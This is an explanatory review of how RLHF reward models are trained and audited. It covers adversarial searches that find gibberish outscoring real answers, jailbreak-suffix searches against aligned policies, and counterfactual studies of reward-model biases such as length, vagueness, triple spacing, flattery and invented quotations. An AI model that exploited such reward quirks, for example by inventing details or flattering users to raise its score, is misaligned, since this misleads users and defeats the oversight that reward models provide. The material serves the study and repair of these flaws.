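# Adversarial inputs as probes of quirks in learned reward models

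## Reward models, aligned policies and adversarial search

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how much people would favour that response. Chatbot developers use reward models in place of human judges. People compare tens of thousands of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a language model against those predictions, which cost far less than asking people again. The resulting language model is an aligned policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action, here a piece of text. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls it an important tool for deploying recent machine-learning systems.

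A reward model learns from a limited sample of judgements, so it will be wrong about some texts, and researchers search for those texts. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to write whatever a leading reward model would score highest. It learned to write gibberish that scored far above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. An input found by searching for a wrong or extreme output is an adversarial input. It is a security problem, and it may also expose a quirk, meaning a systematic preference of the reward model that people on reflection do not share. However, it may instead expose only an accident of one particular network.

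### From text to one number

Language models read and write text in tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary includes words in English and other languages, fragments of words and computer code, emoji, stretches of whitespace, and control tokens that users never see. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Google's Gemma.

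*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides a language model into two parts. The backbone, which is nearly all of the network, turns the tokens so far into a hidden representation, a list of a few thousand numbers. The unembedding matrix turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

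The same probabilities give a measure of how natural a text is by the lights of a given language model. For a text of $T$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token in the text a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were guessing evenly among ten candidates at each step. Fluent text has low perplexity. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024), readable text that the paper's system produced to attack one chatbot had a perplexity of about 19, while gibberish from an older attack had a perplexity of about 105,000. The models in that experiment had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, so a trained language model predicted the gibberish worse than an even guess over the whole vocabulary, which would have scored 32,000.

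A reward model starts as a language model of this sort, called its base model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the unembedding layer with one that outputs a single number. This is still the usual design. Lambert describes the new layer as a small linear head, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden representation. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, one row of 4,096 weights replaces a matrix of roughly 128,000 rows.

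The head takes the hidden representation at the last token as input, because the backbone works from left to right and only that representation can depend on the whole prompt and response. One could also apply the head at earlier positions, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards those outputs in both training and use. Training therefore does not constrain the head's output halfway through a sentence, unless some training response happened to stop there.

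The backbone starts with everything the base model learned from its training text, and preference training only adjusts it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the base model still influenced the scores when two reward models shared the same preference data and training process.

### What preference pairs teach

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which limits how well any model can predict their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest.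 The models predicted the preferences of the contractors they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of the others about 70% of the time. Today a language model with careful instructions often supplies some or all of the labels.

To turn labels into scores, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

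$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores two explanations of why the sky is blue, giving one a 2 and the other a 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring explanation. With scores of 4 and 1, the chance would be 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. For scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring explanation and 1.31 if not. Training changes the weights to lower this loss across all the pairs, which raises the scores of preferred responses relative to those of rejected ones.

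The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, as do −5 and −6. Adding any constant to the scores of all the responses to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, changes none of the probabilities or losses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, concludes that nobody should read a raw score as an absolute measure of value. If an answer about cooking scores 5 and an answer about tax law scores −3, the training gives no reason to think the cooking answer is better.

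In trained models, though, these free constants hold some information about response quality, which the pairwise loss does not require. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled the responses to 378 prompts, selected the 30% with the highest reward-model scores, and looked up how helpful human raters had found them. They then subtracted from each response's score the average score of some other responses to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction does not change the order of responses within any prompt. Yet the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six open reward models in the main test, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had been trained only on pairs. It is hard to say how reliable the information in the constants would be for unusual prompts.

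For adversarial inputs, it is safest to compare a response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues do this, counting an attack as successful when a gibberish response outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Even then, the Bradley–Terry formula does not give a sensible forecast of human preference. In their strongest attack, the average gap was about 26 points, which under the formula implies odds of some 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. The Bradley–Terry interpretation of scores holds, at best, for text that resembles the training pairs.

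### Training a policy against the score

RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues ran it had three steps. They fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations that their contractors had written; they trained the reward model on comparisons; and then they let a copy of the fine-tuned model write responses, scored each one with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. The fine-tuned model from the first step stays frozen during the last one and serves as the reference model. The policy has to raise its reward without moving too far from it:

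$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

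This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model splits its probability equally between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy writes the higher-reward one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.995% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. The free constant for each prompt has no effect here either, because it multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

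The penalty also explains why a policy trained against a flawed reward model can still write normal prose. If each token in a string of 20 gibberish tokens is 100,000 times less likely under the reference model than a token of an ordinary answer of the same length, the whole string is $10^{100}$ times less likely than the answer. For the optimal policy to write the two equally often at $\beta = 0.1$, the gibberish would need a reward about 23 points higher than the answer's. The required difference is smaller for shorter strings and smaller values of $\beta$.

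Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse into a single high-reward answer. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used it in 2026. When the optimisation goes too far anyway, the symptoms include repeated text, sudden changes of language and too many special characters. Some of these also turn up in deliberate adversarial searches. RLHF is itself a search for high-scoring text, and Zhang and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for their attack, removing the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero.

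Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. That factor is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and subtracts one response's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs. For example, let the reference model give each of two responses a probability of 1%, and let the policy give the first 2% and the second 0.5%. At $\beta = 1$ this policy amounts to a prediction that people prefer the first response 80% of the time.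 Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the labels. The logarithm of the ratio then plays the part of a score, which is why it has the name implicit reward. A developer who uses DPO ends up with no separate scorer to examine, only a policy.

### Searching over responses and searching over prompts

The best-known adversarial inputs are images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes them as pictures changed so slightly that people don't notice, yet a classifier that recognised the original gets them wrong. Text has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, and adversarial text may look very strange.

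An adversarial search on a reward model keeps the prompt fixed and varies the response. Christian and colleagues in 2025 asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer, which gives a complete ranking of one-token responses. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token responses, so searches for longer responses have to be selective. They can use reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues did, or follow the network's gradients to promising token swaps. Either way, the search optimizes a numerical objective and produces text that the reward model scores too high or too low, even if no policy has ever written that text.

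To search for adversarial inputs to an aligned policy, the researcher varies the prompt. The researcher starts with a request that the policy would refuse, such as how to make a fake identity card, and looks for a jailbreak suffix, which is extra text that makes the policy comply when added to the request. Because the policy returns text, not a score, the researcher needs a numerical proxy for success. Xie and colleagues describe earlier attacks as raising the probability that the policy gives to one particular harmful reply, but they found many suffixes that did well by this measure and still failed to produce a jailbreak.

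A response with an absurd score is direct evidence of a mistake in the reward model, because the score itself is wrong. A suffix that works on an aligned policy shows only that the policy behaves badly on some prompt. The reward may have been wrong there, or it may have been right but training never visited prompts of that kind, or the fault may come from the pretrained model. Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward, but the jailbreak alone cannot establish that. However, prompt search does not require access to the reward model, and in 2025 Christian and colleagues noted that no major laboratory had openly released one.

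An adversarial input found by search may reflect a pattern in the training data or a blind spot of one particular set of weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial images to patterns in the data that predict the right label but are brittle and mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images are only blind spots. If gibberish scores well with a reward model because it contains a pattern that really did go with preferred responses, other reward models trained on the same pairs should share the fault, and the data needs fixing. If it is a blind spot, a second training run from a different random start could well be free of it.

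Neither answer shows what happens inside the network. The score is a weighted sum of several thousand numbers, so very different internal states can produce the same high score. Behavioural probing uses only a model's outputs, so it cannot distinguish these states on its own.

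## What counts as a quirk of a reward model

A reward model prefers the response it scores higher. This preference is a quirk if it is systematic and people, on reflection, do not share it. To show this, a researcher must show that the preference recurs across many prompts, that it persists when the responses are otherwise the same, and that people who compare the same responses judge differently. Most papers call this a "bias".

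### Label noise, one-off failures and shared preferences

People who label preference pairs make many mistakes, but random mistakes rarely produce quirks. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random. The preferred response now wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the recorded comparisons. It still wins most of them unless at least half the labels are flipped. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and the predicted preferences moved towards 50% instead of reversing. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses.

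Mistakes that lean in one direction do more harm. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably learn them, and gives an example in which the raters' condition raises the chance of preferring one kind of response from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this adds only 0.12 to the difference between the two scores. But if the reference model produced both kinds equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would produce the favoured kind 77% of the time.

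A single response with an absurd score is not enough to establish a quirk. Gibberish that outscores GPT-5's answers shows that a reward model can be badly wrong, but the high score may depend on one exact sequence of tokens. To find a quirk behind it, a researcher would have to identify which feature of the gibberish raises the score, add that feature to responses to other prompts, and see those scores rise too. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) note in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that earlier searches found specific adversarial examples that do not easily translate into general descriptions of such features.

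Finally, a reward model can have a strong and consistent preference that people share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers in which one version had more structure, such as a numbered list. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. On this evidence the preference is not a quirk, even though some readers dislike numbered lists.

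### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers cannot tell from scores on ordinary responses which feature a reward model is responding to, because features are correlated. Long answers tend to contain more information, so a reward model that responded only to information would still give long answers higher scores on average. Researchers therefore use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same answer that differ in one feature.

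It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. A language model usually does the editing, and it may also correct the grammar or alter the tone while adding technical terms. Comparing the edited answer with the original would include the effect of those side changes in the score difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this problem with RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). GPT-4o rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that the side changes affect both scores.

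They applied the method to five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For a question about exercise, for example, one version might say that exercise helps keep blood pressure and weight healthy, while the jargon version might say that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. The four reward models were all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, assembled by the company Skywork.

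The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. The last column of the table shows how miscalibration changed after the extra training described below.

| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Change in miscalibration after extra training, in points (95% interval) |
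|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | a little below people's | about 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Length and vagueness fit the definition of a quirk because the reward models favoured them in most pairs and people did not. Jargon is a weaker case because the models chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time, though still more often than people did.

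The sycophancy result shows why miscalibration alone cannot identify a quirk. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, but they chose the flattering version about as often as people did, so their errors did not lean towards flattery. The structure result is uncertain for a different reason. The paper's appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This may be a copying error, but if GPT-4o really received that instruction, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

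Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each feature and winning the comparison. Averaged over the five features, it was slightly negative for the human judgements (−0.12) and moderately positive for those of the reward models (+0.36).

The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, where jargon was the only difference, people chose the response with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when it is isolated than when it appears with others, as it does in ordinary data. Jargon may often have accompanied real expertise, and a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to credit the jargon itself.

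They then tried to remove the excess preferences. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Relying on the feature doesn't help a model predict the label in these pairs, because only the rejected response has it. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

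The average doesn't show that only the falls for jargon and vagueness are statistically clear, or that the other three features taken together got slightly worse. The largest fall, for vagueness, also rests on weaker human evidence. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, so three of the paper's authors judged the pairs themselves, knowing what the experiment was testing.

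### Searching for quirks that nobody has listed

A study of five chosen features can only confirm or reject suspicions that researchers already have. Wang and colleagues automated the step of forming the suspicions. They define an attribute as a description of some feature of a text in ordinary language, together with a test that decides whether a given text has it. For an attribute $A$, they take counterfactual pairs with and without it and calculate the average difference in reward,

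$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big].$$

They also ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge which response in each pair is better, in place of human judges. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half. The attribute is a bias of the reward model if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that the reward model favours the attribute but the judge more often picks the version without it.

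The search is an evolutionary algorithm that begins with sampled responses to prompts on one topic and the score of each. A language model reads them and proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring responses. Each round tests the candidate attributes on counterfactual pairs, discards the weakest, and keeps those closest to the best available trade-off between a high $R(A)$ and a low $J(A)$. A language model then rewords the survivors to create variations for the next round. After five rounds, Wang and colleagues retested the survivors on new prompts, using three different language models to edit the responses, in case one model's way of editing had produced the effect.

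They ran the search over 20 topics on a leading open reward model from Skywork, which has eight billion parameters. The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest discovery was that the reward model often gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words. The search reached it indirectly, after one sampled response happened to contain a typing error. The first candidate, minor spelling mistakes, lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. A further variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91. Triple spacing raised it by 0.41, though the judge preferred triple-spaced text only 3% of the time. The reward model had the same preference for extra spaces on most topics that involved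 plain-text conversation.

Another quirk is more obviously harmful. In answers about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favored invented quotations from named officials. Wang and colleagues then tested the broader attribute of specific but false details about the event. These details raised the reward by about 2.5 points, but the judge preferred answers containing them in only 16% of pairs. The search had found a narrow instance of a wider quirk, so people need to check its descriptions even when the effect is real.

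A quirk can also be limited to one kind of prompt. The Skywork model preferred lists in answers to requests for how-to guides, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. The requirement that a preference recur must therefore specify a range of prompts. The search can also easily miss features that ordinary language models almost never produce, because its first proposals come from sampled responses. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may likewise never learn some of these quirks in training, because the text is so unlike what the reference model writes.

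He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose features that might explain why one of two responses to a prompt scores higher. An editor then adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. On the question "Why can cattle fly?", adding a plain denial at the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and moving the denial to the end of a better answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. People would presumably agree with both changes, so the early denial explains the score but is not a quirk.

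He and colleagues used the explanations that passed as preferred examples for DPO to improve the explainer. Even after this training, only 38% to 48% of its explanations passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. From 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, they identified six candidate biases, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details and unwarranted decisiveness. A pattern counted as a candidate only if it seemed unrelated to the real quality of the response.

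Training the reward model against these patterns raised its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the quirks.

### When the favoured feature comes with better answers

An experiment with a planted bias shows that counterfactual pairs can give the opposite answer from ordinary responses. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to write two kinds of response to certain prompts. About half were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whether or not it was relevant. The rest were poor or harmful and did not repeatedly mention it. The researchers then scored the model's responses with four reward models built by other groups, none of them trained on its output.

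To check these reward models for a bias towards the word, Hahm and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of responses with similar content, one full of mentions of "AI" and one without any. All four models usually scored the version without the word higher, and the version with it won only 13% to 30% of the comparisons. On the policy's own responses, however, all four gave higher average scores to those that mentioned "AI". One of the four, the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues studied, gave the matched responses an average score of 7.7 without the word and 3.2 with it. Yet it scored the policy's responses that mentioned "AI" 31 points higher on average than those that didn't, because they were much better in other ways.

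None of the four reward models has a quirk for the word "AI", since their preference for it reverses when the rest of the response stays the same. Yet when Hahm and colleagues drew several responses from the policy and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), the winner mentioned "AI" more often as they drew more responses. A reward model can therefore pass a counterfactual test and still amplify an unwanted habit, if the habit tends to appear in the policy's better answers. People also favored responses containing the word. In a survey covering 993 prompts, participants chose a response with the word as the best and one without it as the worst 36% of the time, and did the reverse 1.3% of the time.

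The result was different when Hahm and colleagues trained a new reward model on comparisons between this policy's responses. It preferred the version with the word in 76.9% of the matched pairs, so it had learned a preference for the word itself. On similar matched pairs, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the word 79.4% of the time. The training labels recorded only which response was better, not why, and the word was a reliable sign of the better one. When the researchers mixed such comparisons into an ordinary dataset, 5% of the total was enough to bring the bias back at a similar strength.

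An audit therefore needs to compare both counterfactual pairs, which show whether a feature itself raises the score, and ordinary responses, which show what selection by score will favour in practice. What selection favours depends on the policy as well as on the reward model.

### Whose judgement sets the standard

All of this depends on an estimate of what people prefer, which researchers often get by asking another language model to judge. Strictly speaking, Wang and colleagues' method finds attributes on which two models disagree, and they note that it would work for any two models, even if neither was better. If the judge shares a quirk with the reward model, the method will miss it.

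Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. With such a judge, $J(A)$ for flattery would be well above 0.5, and the search would reject flattery as a candidate however much the reward model favoured it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may favour flattery less, but its agreement with people on each attribute still needs checking. The choice of judge hardly matters for triple spacing. It matters more for candidates that plenty of people would approve of, such as adding brief explanations in brackets, or advising a believer in a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional if the subject is causing distress.

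Asking people directly also leaves uncertainty. For length, 89 of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs had a clear majority, and the reported agreement among the judges was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so only about 16% of these votes were unanimous. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time, although the option of declaring a tie may account for some of the shortfall. The overall lean against longer answers is probably real, since the longer version won only about a third of the pairs. But the verdict on any single pair is close to a guess, and no reward model could match all of them. Skew averages over many pairs, so it is a better guide to a quirk than miscalibration, which depends on getting each pair right.

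Raters may also genuinely disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements in preference data came from causes such as unclear requests or differing tastes in style, rather than careless labelling. A doctor and a patient may want different amounts of jargon in the same answer, so a claim that a reward model overvalues jargon is a claim about a particular audience. A quick vote can also differ from a considered one. A rater who does not know that an event is fictitious may like an answer full of invented details, then change their mind on learning the truth. The definition therefore refers to what people prefer on reflection.

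Researchers can sometimes test for a quirk without estimating taste. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests for a length quirk using school mathematics problems, where a correct answer stays correct however long it is. Each problem has a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words on average, and a padded version of that correct answer of nearly 480 words. A reward model with no length quirk should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. All five reward models tested failed this standard, though several newer ones did so by penalising long answers.

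## Finding the responses a reward model scores highest and lowest

Christian and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token response, which included text that a search starting from sampled responses would miss. For longer responses, they used the reward model's gradients to guide the search.

### Every possible one-token answer

The ten open reward models in the study had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and ranked highly on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. Four were based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which calls for a short answer and makes it fairly clear which answers are good.

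A reward model outputs only one score per input, so Christian and colleagues ran it once for every token in the vocabulary and sorted the tokens by score. When they sorted by probabilities from Gemma language models instead, words such as "The" and "A" often ranked near the top. These words are likely to begin an answer, whereas a reward model scores each token as the whole answer.

Eight of the ten reward models gave their highest score to a form of the word "love", usually in capitals. One Skywork model scored "LIFE" highest, and a Llama-based model from the developer Ray2333 scored "freedom" highest. Ray2333's Gemma-based model was trained on the same preference data, but its highest-scoring words included "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Christian and colleagues thought that the Llama-based model's list,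 with "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery", reflected a more individualistic view of human value.

The scores differ less than the lists suggest. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25, a 53% preference for "freedom" under the Bradley–Terry formula. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at least 0.7 points higher than "freedom", a preference of 67% or more. A 2026 follow-up by Christian and colleagues found a similar split between Gemma-based and Llama-based models in general and traced it to the base models.

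Some of the highest-scoring answers were plainly mistakes. The Gemma-based model put "miraculous" just above "miracle", although only the noun answers the question. Another Llama-based model from Ray2333 gave its second-highest score to a control token that marks the end of a text, which a user would see as an empty reply. Its twenty highest-scoring answers also included several identifiers from code.

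All ten sets of scores had a positive skew, meaning that most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. The skewness statistic, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, ranged from 0.07 to 1.76, so one of the models had almost no skew. In the Gemma-based model from Ray2333, the average score was −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. "LOVE" was about seven standard deviations above the average, but the lowest-scoring token was only about three below it.

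Christian and colleagues suggest that this skew may suit RLHF, which pushes a policy towards the highest scores and so depends most on distinctions among good responses. The skew may also arise simply because a question like this has few good answers and nearly everything else in the vocabulary is about equally useless. The skew alone is therefore not evidence of a quirk.

### Code fragments and words for harm

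The two Ray2333 models seemed to differ even more at the bottom of their rankings. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores, down to about −9.6, to slurs and to words for violence and sexual crime. The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores, down to −11.4, to pieces of code such as function names and rows of asterisks. Christian and colleagues proposed that the Gemma-based model had been shaped more by training for harmlessness and the Llama-based model more by training for helpfulness.

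Other evidence in the two papers counts against this explanation. The two models learned from the same preference data, so a difference in training objectives is unlikely to be the cause. Many pieces of code are single tokens for Llama but not for Gemma, so the Gemma-based model could not score them as one-token responses. When Christian and colleagues listed only the tokens in both vocabularies, about half of the Llama-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were words, including "murderers" and "shootings". When they searched for longer responses that the Gemma-based model scored low, they mostly found code. The models still differ somewhat, since the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring shared tokens included no code. But much of the contrast seems to come from using one-token responses and from how each vocabulary divides text.

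### Asking for the worst thing

Christian and colleagues repeated the exhaustive search with "best" and then "worst" in place of "greatest". The scores for "best" closely matched those for "greatest". Some answers scored well on both the "best" and "worst" questions, including "depends", "impossible", "subjective" and "sonder". Many tokens scored badly on both, including code fragments, slurs and the names of groups of people. The ranking for "worst" was therefore not simply the reverse of the ranking for "best".

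To separate these patterns, they sorted tokens by the sum of the two scores and by the difference. Sorting by the difference gave roughly the expected order, from words such as "love" and "happiness" to "war" and "cancer", though in one Llama-based model the word with the largest difference was "pizza". The sum shows which answers the model scores high or low regardless of the question.

These two orderings are more reliable than a direct comparison of scores from the two prompts, because those scores share no common scale, as Demir, Shen and colleagues note in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). Each prompt's free constant would shift every token's sum, or difference, by the same amount, so it would not affect either ordering.

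Christian and colleagues also tested how strongly the scores depended on a word's emotional tone, using a published list that rates English words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For the "greatest" prompt, scores rose with the rating, and in eight of the ten models they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. The same was true of nine models for "best". For "worst", scores were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, but only five models showed this.

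Christian and colleagues compare this with an experiment on human choices. People tended to choose the holiday with more striking attractions, even though it also had more drawbacks, both when asked which of two holidays they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. They suggest that asking raters which response is better, and never which is worse, may similarly leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. This is plausible but untested. In the Bradley–Terry formula, "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" are the same label, so the wording could matter only if it led raters to make different choices. Testing the idea would require collecting both kinds of label for the same responses and training a reward model on each.

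### Agreement between models, and with people

The ten models' scores are on very different scales. For the "greatest" prompt, one model's scores averaged −30.4 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, while another's averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation below 0.04. Christian and colleagues therefore compared rankings, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

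The human ranking came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among some 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Many of the answers were longer than one word.

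The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means that on average they put about 78% of pairs of responses in the same order. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach", the title of a book. These results suggest that a policy's behaviour could depend on which reward model the developer chose, even though all ten do well on the same benchmark and a developer might reasonably choose any of them.

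Pairs of models ranked the one-token answers more similarly when they had similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, shared a base model or a developer, or were close in size. When Christian and colleagues put all four factors into one regression, leaderboard position accounted for most of the effect. But the three models with the highest positions were all Gemma-based and had 27 billion parameters, so the regression can't cleanly separate the effects of these factors.

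The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29 (range 0.22 to 0.39). At 0.29, a model and the website's users put just under 65% of pairs in the same order. Among the 100 items people ranked highest, τ was 0.19, and among the 100 they ranked lowest, it was 0.08. Most models placed "The Holocaust", which people ranked last, well above the bottom. The table lists some of the largest disagreements.

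| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

It is hard to know how much of this disagreement is due to the reward models. The users are volunteers and probably not representative of any population. They also saw pictures and answered a different question, so someone might rank gravity above nearly everything because life depends on it, yet be puzzled by a chatbot that named gravity as the greatest thing ever. Some items appeared in very few comparisons (six for the rapper Mac Miller, compared with 3,195 for "Evolution"). Most importantly, the website's data do not show which user made which choice, so nobody can calculate how often the users agree with one another. If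 they agree about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did (73%), 65% isn't very far below the best that any model could do.

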